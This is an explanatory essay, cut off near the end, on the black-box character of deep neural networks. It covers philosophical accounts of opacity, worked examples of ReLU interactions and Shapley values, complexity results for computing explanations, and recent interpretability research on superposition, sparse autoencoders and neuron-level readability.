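# Why the black-box character of deep neural networks undermines verification, improvement, learning and accountability

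## The argument and its terms

A deep neural network is a computer model that uses millions or billions of numbers to turn an input, such as a photograph or a typed question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. Training sets these numbers automatically. The people who build or use a network can see its input and output but often cannot tell how one led to the other, which is why the network is called a black box.

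Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gave four reasons why it matters that deep neural networks are black boxes. People need to verify a system before they rely on it, because it may have learned something badly wrong, like the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Developers need to improve the system, and they can find its weaknesses more easily if they know what it is doing. People may also want to learn from it, since a model that has processed millions of examples can pick up patterns that humans missed, as the Go program AlphaGo seemed to when it played a move no expert expected. The last reason is legal. Somebody has to answer for wrong decisions, and if a system refuses someone a loan, that person may want to know why. Samek and his colleagues connect this wish with a "right to explanation" in European rules.

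The argument is short, and most of its difficulty lies in defining "black box" and in deciding how much understanding verification, improvement, learning and accountability each require.

### What a neural network is

A model, in this field, is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it. In a neural network most of the adjustable numbers are weights. Each weight belongs to a connection between two neurons and sets how much the number from one counts in the sum computed by the other. A neuron takes the numbers x₁ to xₙ that reach it, multiplies each by its weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and puts the total through a fixed function g:

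a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation, which it passes to other neurons. A common choice of g turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and b at zero, the total is −2, so the neuron passes on 0. If the first input is 8 instead of 2, the total is 1 and the neuron passes on 1. Anyone can do this calculation on paper. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the input, each later layer works on the activations of the one before, and the last layer gives the output. A network is "deep" if it has several layers between the first and the last.

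Training sets the weights. Developers usually start with random values, run examples through the network, and measure how far its outputs are from the ones they wanted. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and this process repeats an enormous number of times. A chatbot learns mainly by predicting text. Given the conversation so far, it computes a score for every word or part of a word that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the conversation, and repeats the calculation.

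A trained network differs in kind from a program that someone wrote. Suppose a programmer wrote an online shop's chatbot as a list of rules, each included for a reason, and one rule sends the refund page to anyone whose message contains the word "refund". When a customer types "I don't want a refund" and gets the page anyway, the programmer can find the line, see what is wrong with it and fix it.

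The newer chatbot is a trained network. Programmers wrote the code that performs the network's multiplications and the code that trained it, and both may be short and clear, but neither mentions refunds. The chatbot's weights determine how it handles refunds, and because training set those weights, there is no author to ask what a particular weight is for.

### Secrecy, missing skills and sheer scale

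In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons people call algorithms opaque. The owner may keep the system secret, the person looking may lack the technical training to read it, or the computation may be so large and so unlike human reasoning that even an expert with full access cannot follow it.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a chatbot model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026, is an example of all three. At first people could use it only through the company's apps and a programming interface, though the company promised on the Kimi website to release the full weights by November 4. Until then, the model was a black box because its weights were secret, and users could only type questions and read answers.

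Many leading chatbot developers still do not tell users basic facts about their models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, gave OpenAI, Google, Amazon, xAI, Mistral and Midjourney no points for model information, a category that includes size and architecture.

Anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The download contains the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, nearly all of which are weights. Publishing the weights ends the secrecy about them, but a company may still keep other information secret. DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish weights, yet Stanford CRFM gave them only 32 and 26 points out of 100 for transparency. Most people who download the files will still face the second obstacle: they cannot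 read the code that runs the model, and would need a few years of study to learn how.

An engineer at Moonshot who holds every weight, knows the code, and can record every activation while the model answers a question would still struggle to say why it gave that answer and not another. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that leading developers admit they do not fully understand what they have built. The philosopher Claus Beisbart (2026) writes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications produce certain outputs.

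Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further training an earlier model, Kimi K3. K3 has the same 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them at each step, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). A person who did one multiplication a second, day and night, would need about 3,300 years to get through one step, which produces one piece of text. An answer may run to hundreds of pieces. Besides being long, the calculation isn't in terms that people think in, so the person would end up with a very long list of products and nothing on it labelled "refund" or "angry customer".

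The three obstacles should be kept apart because they have different remedies. A disclosure law can end secrecy and a course can supply missing skills, but neither helps the Moonshot engineer. Samek and colleagues address the engineer's problem, which they trace to the "nested non-linear structure" of deep networks. Publishing the weights would not change that structure. Someone refused a loan by a bank's system may face all three obstacles at once, but any information the bank withholds is a separate problem from the network's mathematics.

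### Opaque to whom, and in what respect

Philosophers usually start from the definition of epistemic opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), which is about scientific simulations and predates the present wave of neural networks. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know at that time all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly those that bear on whether one is justified in accepting the result. The process is *essentially* opaque to the person if it is impossible for them, given the kind of being they are, to know all of those elements.

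Here, a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was opaque to its users in October and still is, although they could now know much more about it if they tried. If every one of its 104 billion multiplications is epistemically relevant, the model is essentially opaque to all humans, meaning that no amount of study will make it transparent to them.

The definition leaves open whether every multiplication in a network is relevant. Humphreys notes that one reader of a mathematical proof may count a step as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to state. Similarly, perhaps only a few hundred facts about a network determine whether its answer on refunds should be believed. The definition is also all or nothing, so an engineer who knows all the relevant elements but one is in the same class as someone who knows none. Humphreys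 remarks in a footnote that one could also define partial opacity, but leaves that to the reader.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that the definition itself is too narrow. It may be, since a person could look up each number in a calculation and still not understand why the result came out as it did. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that Burrell and Humphreys both trace opacity to some limitation of the observer, and holds that some opacity in machine learning has a different source. If that is right, cleverer or better-trained observers would not be enough to remove it.

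People can also fail to understand different things about a model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates three things that researchers had grouped under "transparency".

A model as a whole has *simulatability* if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Lipton adds that one might measure this by the total size of the model or by the work that a single prediction takes. Kimi fails by both measures, though they differ a lot. One step would take 3,300 years, and just reading all the parameters at one a second would take some 89,000 years.

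*Decomposability* requires that each part of a model, including every input, parameter and calculation, have an intuitive explanation. For example, a weight in a simple model of flu risk might represent the strength of the link between vaccination and illness. Lipton advises caution even with this interpretation, because the weight can switch from positive to negative depending on whether the model also includes age.

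*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution. In 2016 nobody could give a comparable guarantee for deep networks. Moonshot's engineers know each step of their training procedure, but they could not predict from those steps what the model would do.

A linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions), can be harder to simulate than a compact neural network. These distinctions therefore conflict with the common assumption that linear models and short rules are transparent by nature and networks opaque. Lipton concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable must specify in which sense. Researchers still classify models by these senses. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026),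 for instance, decision trees count as simulatable only because the experimenters limited their depth.

### The argument in premises

Samek and colleagues did not number their steps, but the argument comes out something like this:

1. Deep neural networks are non-linear: their outputs are not simply weighted sums of their inputs.
2. Non-linear models of this kind resist full comprehension: nobody can grasp every step by which they produce an output.
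3. Checking a system, improving it, learning from it and complying with the law each require comprehension of it.
4. So the opacity of deep networks damages all four.

The claim that the networks are non-linear is a mathematical fact, since the function g makes them so. Samek and colleagues argue that comprehension is required much more strongly for some of the four purposes than for others, although the numbered version presents the claim as uniform. In health care, they call models that experts can interpret and verify "an absolute necessity". In the sciences, they hold that only explainable models are useful. They are more careful about legal responsibility, writing that satisfactory answers "may be impossible" with black boxes. Their weaker claim about improvement is that finding weaknesses is harder in a black box, which by itself would mean that opacity hinders developers but doesn't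 stop them. Their stronger claim is that identifying the most appropriate model requires explainability, because models with the same accuracy may rely on very different features of the data.

The bigger problem is that the argument claims deep networks resist *full* comprehension but doesn't specify how much comprehension the four purposes require. If they require full comprehension, the conclusion follows, but that requirement is very hard to believe. Patients rely on doctors, and courts on witnesses, though nobody can trace what happens in the doctors' or witnesses' brains, and Lipton observes that human beings have none of the three forms of transparency. If each purpose requires only *enough* comprehension for that purpose, the requirement is easy to believe, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because someone may know enough about Kimi even if nobody knows everything about it.

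Let K be what a person knows about a model and N what the person needs to know for some purpose. The argument requires that some part of N lies outside K, and somebody has to show this separately for each purpose and each kind of person. The difficulty of fully understanding a model shows only that K does not include everything about it. For example, the owner of the shop with the trained chatbot wants to know whether it promises refunds that the shop does not give, and a few thousand trial conversations might settle that without anyone inspecting the weights. A developer who wants to stop such promises may need to know where in the model or its training data they come from. A customer who was refused a promised refund wants to know who will pay, and may have no interest in the network.

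Samek and colleagues' own practice fits the weaker reading. They describe a network that correctly labelled a photograph "rooster", and a heatmap, an image marking how much each pixel mattered, that highlighted the bird's red comb and wattle. They hold that such a heatmap lets one verify that the system works as intended. Whether or not it does, knowing which pixels mattered falls far short of understanding every step.

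Samek and Müller, two of the earlier paper's three authors, grant in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that transparency is not a key requirement for applications such as online translation, provided the system performs well enough. They also expect a patient to need a simple explanation, a developer to need every available detail, and a regulator to need perhaps only the general patterns that the model has learned.

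The argument should almost certainly refer to enough understanding of a network rather than full understanding. It then becomes four arguments, about verification, improvement, learning and accountability, and one can fail while another holds. For example, a hospital might check a diagnostic model well enough by methods that would teach a biologist nothing about the disease. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) starts from the possibility that people can never completely understand how some models decide, and leaves open which forms of explanation would still serve people's purposes. It also warns that machine learning researchers use the word "explanation" differently from lawyers and philosophers, so everyone can agree that explanations are important while wanting different things.

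## Why non-linear models are hard to comprehend

To see what people lose when a model has the non-linear structure that Samek and colleagues blame for opacity, it helps to start with one that is linear. Take a score with two inputs:

s = 2a + 3b + 1

In the linear model score = 2a + 3b + 1, if a is 4 and b is 5, the score is 8 + 15 + 1 = 24. Of that total, 8 comes from a, 15 comes from b, and 1 is constant. Raising a by one adds 2 to the score whatever the value of b, so a person can understand what a does without considering b. A linear model with 50 inputs has 50 weights to learn, but a person can still consider each input separately.

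### Two neurons are enough for interaction

Now take a network with two inputs and two neurons. Both neurons use the common function g that cuts negative totals to zero, written relu(z) = max(0, z):

f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2·relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

If each input is either 0 or 1, there are four cases.

| x₁ | x₂ | First neuron | Second neuron | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
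| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A hallway light with a switch at each end works the same way: the light is on when exactly one switch is up.

For inputs between 0 and 1, the weights alone don't determine whether raising x₁ raises or lowers the output. At (0.2, 0.2), the inputs add up to 0.4, so the second neuron is at zero and f is x₁ + x₂. A small increase in x₁ raises the output by the same amount, a slope of +1. At (0.8, 0.8), the inputs add up to 1.6 and both neurons are active, so f is 1.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4. Here f equals 2 − x₁ − x₂, so raising x₁ lowers the output, a slope of −1. The output is 0.4 at both points, but x₁ has opposite effects because its effect depends on the value of x₂. This dependence is called an interaction. Sensitivity analysis, one of the heatmap methods that Samek and colleagues present, uses the size of the slope without its sign, so it gives the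 same result at both points.

Interaction also makes it unclear how to divide credit between the inputs. Suppose both inputs go from 0 to 1. If x₁ changes first, the output rises from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 when x₂ changes, so x₁ contributed +1 and x₂ contributed −1. If x₂ changes first, the credits swap. Both splits correctly add up to the total change of 0. In the linear score, the order doesn't matter, because raising a from 0 to 4 adds 8 whether b changes before or after.

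A common compromise is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out the gains of a group among its members. It averages an input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could change. In the notation of Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, the credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

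Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. If v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have changed from 0 to 1, the small network gives

φ₁ = ½·(f(1,0) − f(0,0)) + ½·(f(1,1) − f(0,1)) = ½·1 + ½·(−1) = 0

By symmetry φ₂ is also 0, even though changing either input alone would change the output. An input that never affects the output would also get 0, so the Shapley value can't distinguish it from an input whose effects cancel out.

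The credits also depend on how v is defined. Bassan and colleagues instead define v(S) as the average output when only the inputs in S are known. If the four cases in the table are equally likely, the average output is ½ with no inputs known, still ½ with one input known to be 1, and 0 with both known to be 1. Each input's credit is then −¼. The credits change for the same network because this definition compares the output at (1, 1) with the average output instead of the output at (0, 0). The computation also grows quickly with the number of inputs, and with 20 inputs the formula runs over 524,288 sets for each one.

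### What extra layers add

If neurons only computed weighted sums, a network with a hundred layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. The ReLU function prevents this.

Each relu neuron outputs either zero or its total unchanged. As long as no neuron switches between the two, the network is linear and anyone can read off its slopes, as with s. The two neurons in f switch along the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1, which divide the input plane into three regions. f is 0 in the first region, x₁ + x₂ in the second and 2 − x₁ − x₂ in the third. Every relu network is made up of linear pieces in this way.

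With a single layer, the number of pieces stays fairly modest. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the maximum for n neurons and d inputs as

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. Ten neurons and two inputs allow at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 pieces. Two neurons and two inputs allow four, and f has only three because its two lines are parallel.

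Further layers can multiply the pieces by folding their input. The output of f depends only on the total t = x₁ + x₂. It rises from 0 to 1 as t goes from 0 to 1, and falls back to 0 as t goes from 1 to 2. This is like folding a paper strip in half at t = 1, so that 1.6 lies on top of 0.4. The next layer receives the same values from both halves, so it computes the same results for both. If that layer also makes a fold, there are four pieces between t = 0 and t = 2, and a third layer that folds makes eight. Twenty such layers of two neurons each make 2²⁰ pieces, or just over a million. The same 40 neurons in one layer, working on t alone, could make at most 41.

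For networks in general, Montúfar and colleagues proved a lower limit on the maximum. With L layers of n neurons each, and n a multiple of d, some choice of weights gives at least

(n/d)^(d(L−1)) × [C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d)]

pieces. Five layers of ten neurons on two inputs can therefore have at least 25⁴ × 56 = 21,875,000 pieces, while 50 neurons in one layer can have no more than 1,276. The number can't grow without limit, since each piece corresponds to a pattern of neurons at zero or active, and N neurons have only 2ᴺ such patterns.

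These figures describe what networks can do with well-chosen weights. Montúfar and colleagues point out that the pieces survive small changes to the weights, so the construction doesn't depend on one exact setting, but training may never produce anything like it. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports that real networks have far fewer pieces than the maximum, both before and throughout training. This was true even of networks trained to memorise data, where more pieces would have helped. When a network has many inputs, depth may not raise the maximum. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) finds that a deep network can have more pieces than every single-layer network of the same size only if it has more neurons than inputs. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that would take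 more than 150,528 neurons.

The number of pieces is also a poor guide to how hard a function is to understand. The folded strip has a million pieces, but it is easy to grasp from the instruction "fold in half twenty times". Someone given only the weights of its 40 neurons would find it much harder to understand. Depth allows a few neurons to compute very complicated functions, but a complicated function may still have a short description.

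### How hard it is to compute an answer to "why"

Perhaps people don't need to inspect all the pieces of a model if a computer can answer their questions about it. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how much computation that would take. They imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper. The author might ask for the smallest change that would get it accepted, or for the smallest set of facts that settles the decision whatever the rest of the paper is like. For example, having more than ten pages and a font under 11 points might be enough for rejection. Barceló and colleagues call any set of facts that settles the decision a *sufficient reason*.

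The comparison covered three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. The linear classifiers compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output yes if the sum reaches a threshold.

| Question about one decision | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Relu networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle it? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
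| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the others give a yes? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which usually makes a question practical to answer. For an NP-complete question, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. For a coNP-complete question, a computer can quickly check a counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions are probably harder, because even checking a proposed answer is hard. #P-complete questions require counting the solutions instead of deciding whether one exists.

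To reverse a linear classifier's yes with as few changes as possible, a computer ranks the inputs by how much flipping each would lower the sum, then flips them in order, largest reduction first, until the answer changes. This works because each flip has the same effect on the sum regardless of the others. In the hallway-light network, the inputs interact. If the network answers yes when f is at least ½, its answer at (0, 0) is no. Flipping either input changes the answer to yes, but flipping both leaves it at no, so the effect of several flips can't be worked out by adding up the effects of single ones.

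The hardness results for networks hold because relu neurons can do logic. With inputs of 0 and 1, relu(1 − x) computes "not x", and relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the second neuron in f, computes "x₁ and x₂". A computer can therefore quickly turn any logic circuit into an equivalent network. A fast way to answer these questions for every network would also quickly solve every logic puzzle of the corresponding kind.

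Most computer scientists assume that nobody can do this, but the assumption, written P ≠ NP, hasn't been proved. Ranking the Σ₂ᵖ-complete question above the NP-complete ones requires another assumption of the same sort. The results also concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works for *all* relu networks, but many particular networks, including f, are easy. Barceló and colleagues are careful about this and don't claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability.

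Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for linear classifiers than for decision trees, but counting is harder. A computer can still approximate the count quickly for a linear classifier, which isn't possible for networks under the usual assumptions. The questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues needed a finer measure, a stronger assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights to show that the smallest-change question is harder for 36-layer networks than for 6-layer ones.

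In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating what makes the questions hard by studying models that decide by a vote among simpler models. With two linear classifiers voting, finding the smallest change becomes NP-complete and checking a sufficient reason becomes coNP-complete. With five, finding the smallest sufficient reason is as hard as for a neural network. The two-classifier proof uses the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact target. Roughly, one classifier can test whether a total is at least the target and the other whether it is at most the target, so both output yes only when the total equals the target. For any fixed number of decision trees, however, every question in the table stays polynomial except finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is already hard for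 a single tree.

Additive models let us separate non-linearity from interaction. Each input goes through its own curve, which may bend in any way, and the model adds up the results, so the inputs don't interact in the score. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz proved that the first three questions in the table can be answered in polynomial time for such models if each input can take only a few fixed values. The same is true for continuous inputs if the curves are simple and smooth. But if each curve is itself a neural network, the first two questions become as hard as for ordinary networks, since just finding the highest point of a complicated curve can be hard. So non-linearity without interaction adds little difficulty until the curves get complicated.

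Even in an additive model, inputs can interact when a threshold turns the output score into a yes or no. Whether one input can change the decision then depends on how close the other inputs bring the score to the threshold. For an additive model with simple smooth curves, a computer can find exact Shapley values for the score in polynomial time, but the same task is #P-complete for the yes-or-no decision.

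Even interactions among small groups of inputs can make a network hard to explain. For additive networks, where inputs do not interact, *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes a way to find the smallest sufficient reason, the smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction. The method uses a formal verifier, a program that proves statements about networks, and the number of calls to it grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved that when inputs interact in groups, the problem is as hard as for unrestricted networks, even with a fixed limit on group size. The difficulty comes from overlap, where one input belongs to several groups and links them. If the inputs fall into small clusters with no interactions between them, the problem is manageable again.

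Refaeli and colleagues tried the clustered version on nine data sets. On HELOC, a set of applications for home-equity credit, the smallest sufficient reason contained 21 percent of the inputs on average. A standard method, which drops inputs one at a time while the verifier can still prove that the decision holds, left 55 percent for the same model. The proofs cover only small changes in the inputs outside the reason, and each took about 12 minutes on average. Still, an applicant would get a much shorter reason that is proven. Restricting interactions can reduce accuracy. On a bike-rental data set, accuracy rose from 91.6 to 93.0 percent when the permitted groups grew from two inputs to four, but with groups of four the method struggled to finish.

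The difficulty depends on the question as well as the model. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extended this approach from single decisions to a model's overall logic, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) found that questions about the overall logic can be easier to answer than questions about single decisions. For example, it is NP-hard, even for a decision tree, to find a set of inputs that usually settles a single decision and includes none that could be left out. Finding such a set for a model's decisions on average over a fixed data set takes polynomial time, even for a neural network.

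Explaining a single prediction can be hard to compute because learning one more fact can make that prediction less certain. Suppose a model outputs yes whenever x₁ or x₂ is 1, and all four cases are equally likely. The chance of a yes is three in four, but learning that x₂ is 0 cuts it to one in two. Averaged over all cases, an extra fact never makes the predictions less certain, so a computer can discard inputs one by one without backtracking. A regulator might therefore get a guaranteed answer about which inputs generally matter to a network, even when it is too hard to compute which inputs mattered for one loan applicant.

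### Easy non-linear models and hard linear ones

A model can be non-linear and still be easy to understand. Schoolchildren learn to draw x², which is non-linear because raising x from 1 to 2 adds 3 to x², while raising it from 2 to 3 adds 5. The function has only one input, so it has no interactions between inputs.

A short decision tree can be non-linear and still easy to follow. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who earns less than €20,000, and refuses other people only if their debts exceed half their income. The effect of debt then depends on income, because debt makes no difference below €20,000 but can decide the matter above it. The decision also jumps from yes to no instead of changing smoothly. Samek and Müller describe shallow decision trees, along with linear models, as "intrinsically interpretable".

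A linear model can also be very hard to understand. Lipton points out that one with enough inputs is hard to simulate, and a million is certainly enough. Correlated inputs add to the difficulty. Suppose a and b are equal in every example in the data. Then 2a + 3b + 1 and 100a − 95b + 1 always give the same score, and the data can't show which is better. Yet b raises the score in the first formula and lowers it steeply in the second. Both formulas are easy to read, but someone who concluded from the second that b is harmful would be making a claim about cases where b changes and a doesn't, and the data contain no such cases. With a million inputs that overlap in thousands of ways, a reader would know every coefficient but have little idea of what the model had picked up from the data.

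A large system can still be comprehensible. A computer's operating system has millions of lines of code, full of conditions that depend on other conditions, and no engineer has read them all. But an engineer can find the code that handles printing and fix it, because people divided the system into parts, named them and limited how they affect one another. The system is like the shop's list of chatbot rules on a larger scale, and its parts resemble the separate clusters that made explanation manageable for Refaeli and colleagues.

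Training doesn't give engineers a plan of how a network works, and this is a problem even in tiny networks. *AlgZoo*, a collection that the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that the researchers believed they more or less fully understood had only 32 parameters, so size is unlikely to be the main obstacle to understanding these networks.

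Knowing exactly what a network was trained to do doesn't reveal how it does it. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks that learned clock arithmetic, in which 10 plus 5 makes 3. Earlier researchers had worked out one method that such a network used, the "Clock". The new experiments found networks that used a different method, the "Pizza", or something more complicated, and some that ran several copies of a method in parallel. The researchers could still sort the networks automatically by method, so the networks had a structure that people could find, although nobody had designed it. Finding such structure is harder in larger networks, partly because a single neuron may help represent several features at once.

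The second premise of the argument, that deep networks resist full comprehension, is right about large networks, but "non-linear" is too broad a reason for it. Non-linearity matters mainly because it lets inputs interact, so people can't understand them one at a time and add up what they have learned. They must consider combinations instead, which is easy for two switches in a hallway but hopeless for a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, unless they know which combinations they can ignore. The people who wrote a program can usually tell them, but a trained network has no author who could. A network's interactions and scale are fixed once training ends, but people can still learn more about its structure. If researchers found a good description of how Kimi works, the model would be just as non-linear but far easier to comprehend.

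## How much of a large network people can read today

To describe how a network works, researchers often start with single neurons. They run many pictures or texts through the network, collect the ones that make a neuron most active, and look for what these have in common. If a neuron is active only for dog snouts, they can label it "dog snout" and go on to the next. Elhage and colleagues wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that it would be "very convenient" if neurons matched features of the input (quoted in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*).

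Many neurons don't seem to have a single function. The best-known example is in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, where one neuron was active both for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it appears to have several unrelated functions. When it is active, a reader can't tell whether the network has detected a cat or a car, so the label "cat or car" is little help in following what later layers do with the neuron's output.

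### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Suppose a network has only two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and needs to represent cats, cars and boats. Training could give each feature its own pair of activations:

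cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer tests for a feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's two numbers and adding the results. For a picture of a cat, the activations are (1, 0), and the totals are 1 for cat, −0.5 for car and −0.5 for boat. Relu turns the negative totals into zero, leaving only cat. If a cat and a car appear together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and cat and car both come out at 0.5, half of what they should be. Two neurons can therefore handle three features, with errors when features coincide. This is a worthwhile tradeoff if cats and cars rarely share a picture, and it improves in larger networks because the number of patterns that barely interfere with one another can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

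In this example the first neuron is polysemantic, since all three features change its activation. But polysemantic neurons can have other causes, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. With only two features, training might still set cat = (1, 1) and car = (1, −1), so that both neurons respond to both features even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

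If superposition is the right explanation, people should stop labelling neurons and look for the patterns. Researchers built sparse autoencoders to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which takes the list x of activations from the first, turns it into a much longer list h, and then tries to rebuild x from h:

h = relu(Wx + b)
x̂ = Dh + c

Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the following quantity small:

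|x − x̂|² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ)

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second is a penalty on the entries of h, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For the cats, cars and boats, a successful autoencoder would have three entries in h, and a picture of a cat would make only one of them non-zero. People then label the entries of h instead of the neurons.

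With a sparse autoencoder, researchers read an imperfect copy of a network's activations. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) describes experiments that put this copy back into a language model's residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. The model's predictions usually became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power, so the copy lacked information the model needed. Sparse autoencoders can also find readable-looking features in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

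In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to solving particular safety problems directly.

### The claim that networks are "already clean"

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had given up too early on understanding networks through their neurons. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of AI models. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found the circuit, or group of connected neurons, that researchers later used to introduce superposition. In this circuit, the network seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later layer reads that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no other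 published circuit that shows a network storing and recovering a feature this way.

According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, he also found that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars. If so, the neuron responds to a single feature, and people had mislabelled it.

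Cammarata's strongest evidence against superposition in InceptionV1 comes from retraining it. In the original, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He reports that 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts. For example, a smaller version had a single neuron for cars where a larger one had several for different kinds of car. Superposition predicts instead that a network short of neurons will represent unrelated features in the same neuron. This tests the hypothesis directly, but on an image classifier, which has a much narrower task than a chatbot.

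From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and about 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood.

A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. Unlike the relu neurons described earlier, neurons in recent language models can have activations of either sign, because each computes two weighted sums, puts one through a smoothed version of relu, and multiplies the result by the other. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the residual stream. A positive activation adds some amount of w and a negative one subtracts it, and the two can serve different purposes. A neuron that detected Colorado with its positive pole and knitting with its negative pole would count as two poles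 with one job each. If 90 percent of poles had one main job, and the two poles of a neuron were independent of each other, both poles would have one main job in only 81 percent of neurons.

The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researchers ignore it. Cammarata describes a neuron that activates strongly for the *Titanic* and more weakly for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Someone who looks only at its strong activations will miss these related subjects. The result also depends on whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. For strong activations in the small samples he examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He included an overall number partly because early readers felt lost without one, and he warns against relying on it too heavily.

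He attributes most of the remaining untidiness to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron takes on new jobs during training that build on its earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call these jobs unrelated because they wouldn't see how one led to the next.

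Earlier estimates were far lower. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The same year, researchers at Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. These studies used other models, weaker tools and different criteria, so most of the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent could come from better methods, better networks or an easier test. The 90 percent estimate would be more convincing if outsiders labelled the same neurons without seeing Goodfire's labels.

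### What researchers measured

Arora, Wu and colleagues returned to neurons before Cammarata did. Their January 2026 paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that neurons described a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders did. The team used this sparsity to trace which neurons caused a given output.

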